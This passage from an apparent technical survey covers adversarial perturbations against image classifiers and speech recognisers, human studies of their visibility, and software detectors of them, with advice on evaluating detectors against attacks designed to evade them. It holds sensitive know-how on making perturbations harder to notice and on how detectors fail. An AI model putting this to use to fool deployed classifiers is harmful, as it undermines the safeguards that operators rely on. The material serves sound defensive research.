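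The 30% can only be used to rank the attacks, because participants had to mark exactly half of the 40 images as perturbed. They had been told that only half were, but in fact all of them were. The average over the four attacks would therefore have been 50% however visible the perturbations were. In a separate test with equal numbers of changed and unchanged images, people flagged 42% of the images from the newer M-Attack at 16/255 and 27.4% at 8/255. The 27.4% is far below the 80% in the bird study at the same budget.

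Careful placement can also hide a patch, a perturbation confined to one part of the image. *IAP* (2025) describes an attack that chooses where to put the patch and designs its pattern to be hard to see. Twenty-eight people with a background in machine learning compared patched images with the originals and identified the patched one 4.2% of the time, compared with 94.5% for an attack without these features. The test doesn't separate the effect of the location from that of the pattern.

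Detection rates mean little without false-alarm rates. If viewers flag 42% of the changed images and 40% of the unchanged ones, they are close to guessing. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for studying whether people notice the changes, has each participant rate how modified an image looks on a scale, which records doubt that a yes-or-no answer would miss. Each participant rates 106 images, including real ones and six attention checks.

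A change can also influence people who don't consciously notice it. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) showed people two perturbed versions of a picture and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. Neither looked like a cat, but when forced to choose, people picked the version that the attack had pushed towards "cat" more often than chance would explain. This slight bias appeared even when no pixel intensity had changed by more than 2 levels out of 255.

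### A smaller change or a better-placed one

Zhao and colleagues argue that people may notice a larger change less if the attacker puts it in the right place, whereas Li and colleagues consider a small enough norm sufficient to keep a change from being noticed. Neither group tested its attack on viewers in these experiments, so both rely on measures and sample images.

PerC-AL did much better in the tests by Zhao and colleagues than in the comparison with PGD-Imp. In their untargeted test, its mean ℓ2 norm was 0.51, a quarter of what Li and colleagues measured. Both tests used 1,000 iterations and ImageNet-style photographs, but Zhao and colleagues attacked a different network, Inception v3. The network may explain some of the difference, and the settings may explain the rest.

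A fairer test of the argument compares PerC-AL with a minimum-norm attack such as DDN. In the same untargeted test, DDN had a mean ℓ2 norm of 0.32 and a typical colour distance of 0.16 per pixel. PerC-AL had a larger norm, 0.51, but a smaller colour distance, 0.09. Both colour distances are so far below 1 that viewers would probably see neither change. So on undefended networks, Li and colleagues are probably right that the extra term is unnecessary.

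The case for placement is stronger when the perturbation has to be large, as it does against a robust model or when the attacker wants the example to transfer. Many viewers can see a change at 8/255 or 16/255, and the M-Attack comparison suggests that how the attack uses its budget affects how many people notice. The lower LPIPS scores that Shirian and colleagues obtained by capping ℓ1 attacks also support this. A direct test would show viewers images from a minimum-norm attack and a perceptual attack on the same robust model, along with unchanged images.

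### Perturbations in sound

A recording is a list of numbers too, one for the air pressure at each instant, so the same attacks apply to speech recognition. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, made a recogniser transcribe recordings as sentences of their choice. They measured the perturbation by its peak relative to the peak of the recording, in decibels:

20 · log₁₀(max|δᵢ| / max|xᵢ|).

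A perturbation with a peak of 0.01 in a recording with a peak of 0.5 has a relative loudness of −34 dB. Their attack minimises the squared ℓ2 norm plus a weighted transcription loss, under a limit on relative loudness. Whenever it succeeds, it lowers the limit and continues, as their image attack for ℓ∞ does with its threshold. The resulting perturbations averaged −31 dB, or a peak about 3% of that of the speech. They compare this to the difference between a quiet room and a person talking.

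A single limit on the perturbation for a whole recording suits hearing about as well as an ℓ∞ budget suits sight. A loud word sets the peak, but noise that it would drown out can be audible in the pause that follows. Pitch also matters, because a loud sound hides, or masks, quieter sounds much better when they are close to it in frequency.

Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) used masking in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*. For each short stretch of the recording, they calculated how loud an added sound can be at each frequency before a listener should hear it. Their attack first finds a perturbation that produces the target sentence under an ordinary limit on its amplitude. It then adds a penalty for any part that exceeds the masking threshold. If the threshold at some frequency is 30 dB, a component at 25 dB incurs no penalty and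 one at 36 dB is penalised for the 6 dB excess. The penalty's weight rises while the attack succeeds and falls when it fails.

The attack kept a 100% success rate on full sentences, and Qin and colleagues call the results effectively imperceptible, based on a listening study. The masking penalty resembles the texture weighting that Zhao and colleagues tried on images, since both allow larger perturbations where the original audio or image hides them.

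## Whether software can detect the change

An operator can screen a model's inputs with a detector, a program that flags suspicious inputs and lets the rest through. The detection rate is the share of adversarial inputs it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of clean inputs it flags. As with human viewers, the detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate.

Detectors rely on two signals. One is the traces that the perturbation leaves in the image or in the model's internal activations. Fixed-budget attacks leave the strongest traces because they use almost the whole budget. The other signal is how close the input is to the decision boundary. An attack that searches for the smallest perturbation, or stops at the first success, leaves only faint traces, but its image lies just past the boundary, where a little random noise often restores the correct label.

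### How noise affects the two-coordinate example

The second signal has an exact formula in the two-coordinate example. Suppose a detector adds independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each coordinate, and ignore the box constraint. The margin is 2 − (3δ₁ + 4δ₂), so the noise changes it by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1 × √(3² + 4²) = 0.5. A perturbation of norm r along (0.6, 0.8) has a margin of 2 − 5r, and the noise restores the correct label with probability

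Φ(−(r − 0.4) / 0.1),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Only the distance past the boundary, r − 0.4, matters. The clean input is 0.4 from the boundary, or four standard deviations, so noise changes its label in about 0.003% of cases.

For comparison, a hypothetical residue detector measures how far an input lies from a typical one along (0.6, 0.8). If this measurement has a standard deviation of 0.25 on clean inputs, a threshold of 0.41 gives a false-alarm rate of 5%. The table shows how both detectors respond to perturbations from earlier sections, assuming the original input was typical.

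| Perturbation | Norm | Label reverts in one noisy copy | Label reverts in at least one of 20 | Residue detector flags it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDN, sixth success | 0.406 | 48% | over 99.9% | 49% |
| PGD, stopped at first success | 0.45 | 31% | 99.9% | 56% |
| PGD, full budget of 0.5 | 0.50 | 16% | 97% | 64% |
| Carlini–Wagner with κ = 1 | 0.60 | 2% | 37% | 77% |

The smallest perturbation in the table is the hardest for the residue detector to detect but the easiest for the noise test, so a smaller perturbation is not always harder to detect.

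The noise calculation is the same for a linear model with any number of coordinates, because only the component of the noise that points towards the boundary matters.

Some clean inputs are closer to the boundary than the one in the example. A clean input 0.05 away changes its label in 31% of noisy copies, the same rate as the early-stopped PGD example. A test that only counts label changes can't distinguish the two, so its false-alarm rate depends on how many clean inputs lie close to the boundary.

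### Feature squeezing

The detector in *Feature Squeezing* removes detail from the image instead of adding noise. It makes several simplified copies, for example by reducing the number of intensity levels, replacing each pixel with the median of a small window, or averaging similar patches. For each copy, it adds up the absolute differences between the model's probabilities for the copy and for the original, which gives a score between 0 and 2. It flags the image if the highest score exceeds a threshold chosen to give about 5% false alarms.

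The table gives results for a CIFAR-10 classifier, where the false-alarm rate was 4.9%. The attackers did not know about the detector. Each detection rate comes from only about 50 images.

| Attack | Mean ℓ∞ norm | Mean ℓ2 norm | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.016 | 0.86 | 21% |
| BIM (iterated FGSM) | 0.008 | 0.37 | 55% |
| DeepFool | 0.028 | 0.24 | 77% |
| Carlini–Wagner ℓ∞ | 0.012 | 0.45 | 98% |
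| Carlini–Wagner ℓ2 | 0.034 | 0.29 | 100% |
| Carlini–Wagner ℓ0 | 0.650 | 2.10 | 98% |

The two sign attacks, FGSM and BIM, are the crudest in the table and were the hardest to detect. *Feature Squeezing* suggests that this is because they make larger changes, but the norms don't fit that explanation well. The detector caught 98% of the Carlini–Wagner ℓ∞ examples, although their ℓ2 norm was higher than BIM's. How far the examples lie past the decision boundary may explain more, since FGSM and BIM raise the loss, while Carlini–Wagner stops pushing examples further past the boundary once they reach a chosen margin. The experiment did not measure that distance.

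DeepFool's perturbations barely cross the boundary, which limits how high the detector's score can go. This may explain why the detector missed 23% of them. Suppose the model gives the wrong class a probability of 0.55 and the true class 0.45. Even if squeezing raises the true class to 1, the score is only 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.1, just below the threshold of 1.14. An operator can catch such images by also checking the model's confidence, which averaged 92% on clean images and 73% on DeepFool's.

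The best way to simplify an image depends on the norm that the attack minimises. Reducing each colour to 16 levels detected 94% of the Carlini–Wagner ℓ2 examples but only 19% of the ℓ0 ones. Coarser levels erase many small changes but leave a large change to a single pixel. A 2×2 median filter removes isolated pixels and detected 98% of each type.

Detection rates also fell when *Feature Squeezing* allowed fewer false alarms. On CIFAR-10, lowering the false-alarm rate from 4.9% to 1.3% reduced detection from 85% to 62%. On handwritten digits, lowering it from 4.0% to 0.4% reduced detection from 98% to 79%.

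### Measuring how the scores drift under noise

Adding noise can reveal an adversarial example even when it doesn't restore the correct label. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) tested this on PGD examples in *The Odds are Odd*. On a CIFAR-10 network, the PGD examples were on average farther from the nearest decision boundary than clean images were (a mean ℓ2 distance of 0.37, compared with 0.27), and adding noise did not generally restore the correct label.

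The detector adds noise to many copies of the input and measures the average change in the gap between the predicted class's logit and each other class's logit. It compares each change with the usual change for clean images of the same predicted class. Suppose the model labels an image "cat", with the "dog" logit 3 points lower, and noise narrows the gap to 1 on average. The label is still "cat", but the gap has narrowed by 2. For clean cat pictures, noise narrows this gap by only 0.2 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3, so this change is six standard deviations above the mean. The detector flags the image, and "dog" is the likely true class.

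A linear model would not show this signal, because noise leaves its average margin unchanged. The drift comes from the curvature of real networks. Roth and colleagues found that adversarial examples lie in narrow, cone-shaped regions surrounded by the original class, so a random step tends to lead back towards that class.

At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on three CIFAR-10 networks, the detector caught 94–99% of PGD examples, with false-alarm rates of 0.2–1.4%. At 2/255 on five ImageNet networks, it caught at least 99.6%, with a false-alarm rate of at most 1.9%. The detection rate barely changed between 10 and 1,000 PGD iterations, as we would expect if projection keeps the perturbation at the same size.

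The Carlini–Wagner ℓ2 attack was harder to detect than ℓ∞ PGD. On one CIFAR-10 network, the detection rate was 91.6% with 4.8% false alarms, compared with 95.0% and 0.8% for PGD. Being close to the boundary did not make the Carlini–Wagner examples easier for this detector to catch. Roth and colleagues calibrated the detector on ℓ∞ perturbations and think calibrating it on ℓ2 ones would improve the result. They also found that detection improved as the perturbation budget grew. A test for drift can therefore work better on large perturbations, even though a test that counts label changes works better on small ones.

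The method is slow because it uses 256 noisy copies for every type and strength of noise. Roth and colleagues report that using one type of noise and fewer copies works nearly as well and takes about a tenth of the time.

### Combining noise with distance to the boundary

A clean photograph withstands random noise, yet an attack can usually change its label in a few steps. Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, use this combination as a sign that nobody has altered the image. Their detector makes two kinds of measurement:

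- how much the predicted probabilities change under Gaussian noise;
- how many PGD steps it takes to change the label, both to a chosen class and to any other class.

The detector flags the image if any of these values is too high. The noise measurement catches images just past the boundary, and the step count catches those that lie unusually deep inside a class. In a linear model, both measurements depend only on the distance to the boundary, so an adversarial example at a normal distance would pass. Yu and colleagues argue that on a real network it is hard for an adversarial image to pass both tests. In their ImageNet tests, adversarial images that were as resistant to noise as clean ones usually needed many more steps to change class.

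The tests compared two ℓ∞ limits on ImageNet, with attackers who did not know about the detector. The figures are detection rates at a 5% false-alarm rate.

| Detector | Limit 0.03: PGD | Limit 0.03: C–W loss | Limit 0.1: PGD | Limit 0.1: C–W loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 97.6% | 98.1% | 89.6% | 57.0% |
| Feature squeezing | 66.9% | 30.4% | 57.2% | 1.4% |

Both detectors did worse at the larger limit, although changes of up to 0.1 are often visible to people. Among these studies, this is the clearest case of larger perturbations being harder for software to detect.

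The "C–W" attack in Yu and colleagues' study used Carlini and Wagner's logit-based loss inside a fixed ℓ∞ limit, so it did not minimise the perturbation. The feature-squeezing rates of 30.4% and 1.4% therefore don't contradict the much higher rates for the original Carlini–Wagner attacks. Readers of a detection study should check which version it used.

The combined detector is slow, taking about five seconds to check a clean image, mostly because it has to run PGD on the image. It also depends on a model that tolerates noise. The ImageNet network tolerated noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, but the CIFAR-10 network tolerated only 0.01, and Yu and colleagues advise against using the detector on models that tolerate so little noise.

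### Looking for patterns in the frequencies

Residue can be hard to see pixel by pixel because it varies with the picture. *SpectralDefense* (2021) therefore examines the image's Fourier transform, which breaks the image down into regular waves of different frequencies and directions. A repeated pattern stands out because its contributions add up. If every pixel in one colour channel of a 32×32 image is raised or lowered by 8/255 in a checkerboard pattern, all 1,024 changes add up at a single frequency to about 32. Random changes of the same size largely cancel and give about 1. Real perturbations fall between these extremes.

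Lorenz, Harder and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain*, trained simple classifiers to recognise such patterns. One version uses only the image, and the other uses the model's internal activations. They tested both on images that AutoAttack had perturbed at five ℓ∞ budgets.

They report the share of attacks that the detector missed and the F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct. The false-alarm rates in the next table are calculated from these two figures, assuming equal numbers of clean and attacked images. All results are for the image-only detector. "Undetected" is the share of all images on which the attack succeeded and the detector missed it.

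| ε | CIFAR-10: missed | False alarms | Undetected | ImageNet: missed | False alarms | Undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 0% | 4% | 0% | 0.7% | 29% | 0.7% |
| 4/255 | 0.3% | 13% | 0.3% | 8.7% | 45% | 8.7% |
| 2/255 | 5.3% | 28% | 4.9% | 28.0% | 67% | 28.0% |
| 1/255 | 22.7% | 41% | 11.3% | 43.7% | 55% | 43.6% |
| 0.5/255 | 46.7% | 41% | 5.8% | 42.0% | 55% | 40.7% |

Smaller budgets make this detector much less useful. On ImageNet at 1/255, it flags about 56% of attacked images and 55% of clean ones, which is no better than chance. Even at 8/255, where it reportedly detects 99.3% of attacked images, it also flags more than a quarter of clean ones. At that budget, the version that uses internal activations detected 98.7% of attacked images and flagged only about 5% of clean ones.

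On CIFAR-10, attacks most often succeed undetected at a budget of 1/255. At half that budget, the detector misses a larger share of the successful attacks, but AutoAttack succeeds on only 12% of images. The ImageNet model is more vulnerable, and the attack still succeeds on 97% of images at 0.5/255, at least before rounding to 8-bit levels.

Lorenz and colleagues also tested AutoAttack's four component attacks separately at 8/255. The table gives F1 scores in per cent. A detector that flagged every image would score 67 if half the images were clean.

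| Detector and data | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted | Square | FAB, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image only, CIFAR-10 | 94 | 91 | 64 | 60 |
| Internal activations, CIFAR-10 | 96 | 93 | 75 | 55 |
| Image only, ImageNet | 82 | 77 | 78 | 60 |
| Internal activations, ImageNet | 97 | 96 | 92 | 52 |

FAB, the only minimum-norm attack of the four, had the lowest score in every row. Its perturbations can be much smaller than 8/255, so the result supports the idea that minimum-norm attacks leave less residue. However, the comparison doesn't separate the effect of a perturbation's size from that of its pattern. Running AutoAttack in its standard mode hides FAB's low score, because that mode runs FAB only on images where both versions of APGD have failed.

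The tests also favoured the detector because Lorenz and colleagues trained it on examples from the same attacks they tested it on. The tests don't show how well it would work on new attacks, other data sets or other networks.

### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies still find small fixed-budget perturbations harder to detect than large ones. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) tested a detector called EPS-AD on unseen transferred attacks. Its average AUROC, the probability that a random adversarial image gets a more suspicious score than a random clean one, was 0.94 at budgets of 8/255 and 16/255 and notably lower at 4/255. The paper therefore uses 4/255 as its main budget. *Pulling Back the Curtain* (2025) tests its detector at 8/255 and 16/255, so their results are not directly comparable.

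*A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) uses two scores computed inside the model. The first tests whether the activations in different layers are consistent with each other. Small networks, trained only on clean images, try to reconstruct the activations of earlier layers from those of the last, and large errors concentrated in a few layers suggest that the image has been altered. The second score tests whether slight transformations of the image change the prediction more than the change in internal activations would suggest.

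As ε rises from 0.01 to 0.1, the first score generally rises and the second often falls, much as in the two-coordinate example. Combining the scores lets one compensate when the other is weak. Yun and colleagues also found direct support for the idea behind the first score when they compared clean images with altered versions on 12 combinations of data and model. The change grew unusually fast between two layers in 88% of attacked images, but in only 4% of images with harmless alterations.

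A detector can also examine several images together. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares a batch of incoming images with a set of clean ones, measuring how widely the model's internal features are spread and how they respond to Gaussian noise. To set the threshold, it mixes the two sets, splits them at random many times and recalculates the difference each time. If the detector raises an alarm when the real difference exceeds, for example, 95% of the random ones, about 5% of clean batches will trigger a false alarm.

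Testing images in batches helps because a signal that is weak in each image can become clear over many. An older test that compares average features detected 91% of adversarial batches of 100 images but only 59% of batches of 20. With the new measurements, Zhou and colleagues detected nearly every adversarial batch of ten images at a budget of 4/255. Their method also did better than earlier batch tests at budgets from 1/255 to 8/255, against both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks, and when as few as 20% of the images in a batch were adversarial.

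An alarm from a batch test doesn't identify the altered image. It also doesn't prove an attack, because any change in the kind of images coming in, such as a switch to a new camera, may trigger it. Zhou and colleagues suggest using the alarm to start other defences or send the images to a person.

### How to evaluate a detector

Most of the detection rates above are for attackers who did not know about the detector. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten published detectors, and all of them failed against attacks designed to evade them. They conclude that the properties these detectors rely on are not intrinsic to adversarial examples. An evaluation must therefore include attacks designed to evade the detector, and count an attack as successful only if it both fools the model and goes undetected.

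Later detectors have also done worse in such tests. On one CIFAR-10 network, the detection rate of Roth and colleagues' detector fell from 99.1% to 71.4%, even though its false-alarm rate rose from 0.2% to 4.5%. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) notes that other researchers later found further flaws in the method. On ImageNet, Yu and colleagues' detector caught at least 49% of adversarial images at a false-alarm rate of 20%, and at least 26% at a rate of 10%. Flagging images at random would catch 20% and 10%, so the detector still helped, but it missed many attacks. Feature squeezing caught almost no adversarial images in the same tests.

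The size limit has to apply throughout such an attack. *Feature Squeezing* reports that an attack designed for its detector succeeded on 68% of handwritten digits without a limit, but on only 1% after the perturbations were clipped to ε = 0.3. If the clipping came after the search, the detector is probably weaker than the 1% suggests, since clipping afterwards also ruined many of the ℓ1 attacks that Shirian and colleagues tested.

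The false-alarm rate matters most when attacks are rare. Suppose one input in 1,000 is adversarial, and a detector catches 85% of adversarial inputs but wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. Out of 100,000 inputs, it flags 85 adversarial ones and 4,995 clean ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are real. Evaluations should therefore report detection rates at several false-alarm rates, including some well below 5%, and measure false alarms on the kind of clean images the system will receive.

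Testers should cover both signals by using full-budget PGD, whose perturbations go far past the boundary, and minimum-norm attacks, whose perturbations barely cross it. Testing with only one kind reveals little about how well the detector handles the other. Testers should also vary ε and the norm, and include some attacks not used to train or calibrate the detector. They should save the images as 8-bit files first, so that the detector doesn't learn to recognise fractional intensities that no real file contains.

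*GraphRectify* (October 2026), a detector study, follows part of this advice. Its final tests use four attacks that take the detector into account, and use the same images and random starting points for every method. But all four attacks, including the one named after Carlini and Wagner, work within a fixed ℓ∞ limit. Adding DDN or FAB would test the detector on perturbations that leave much less residue.
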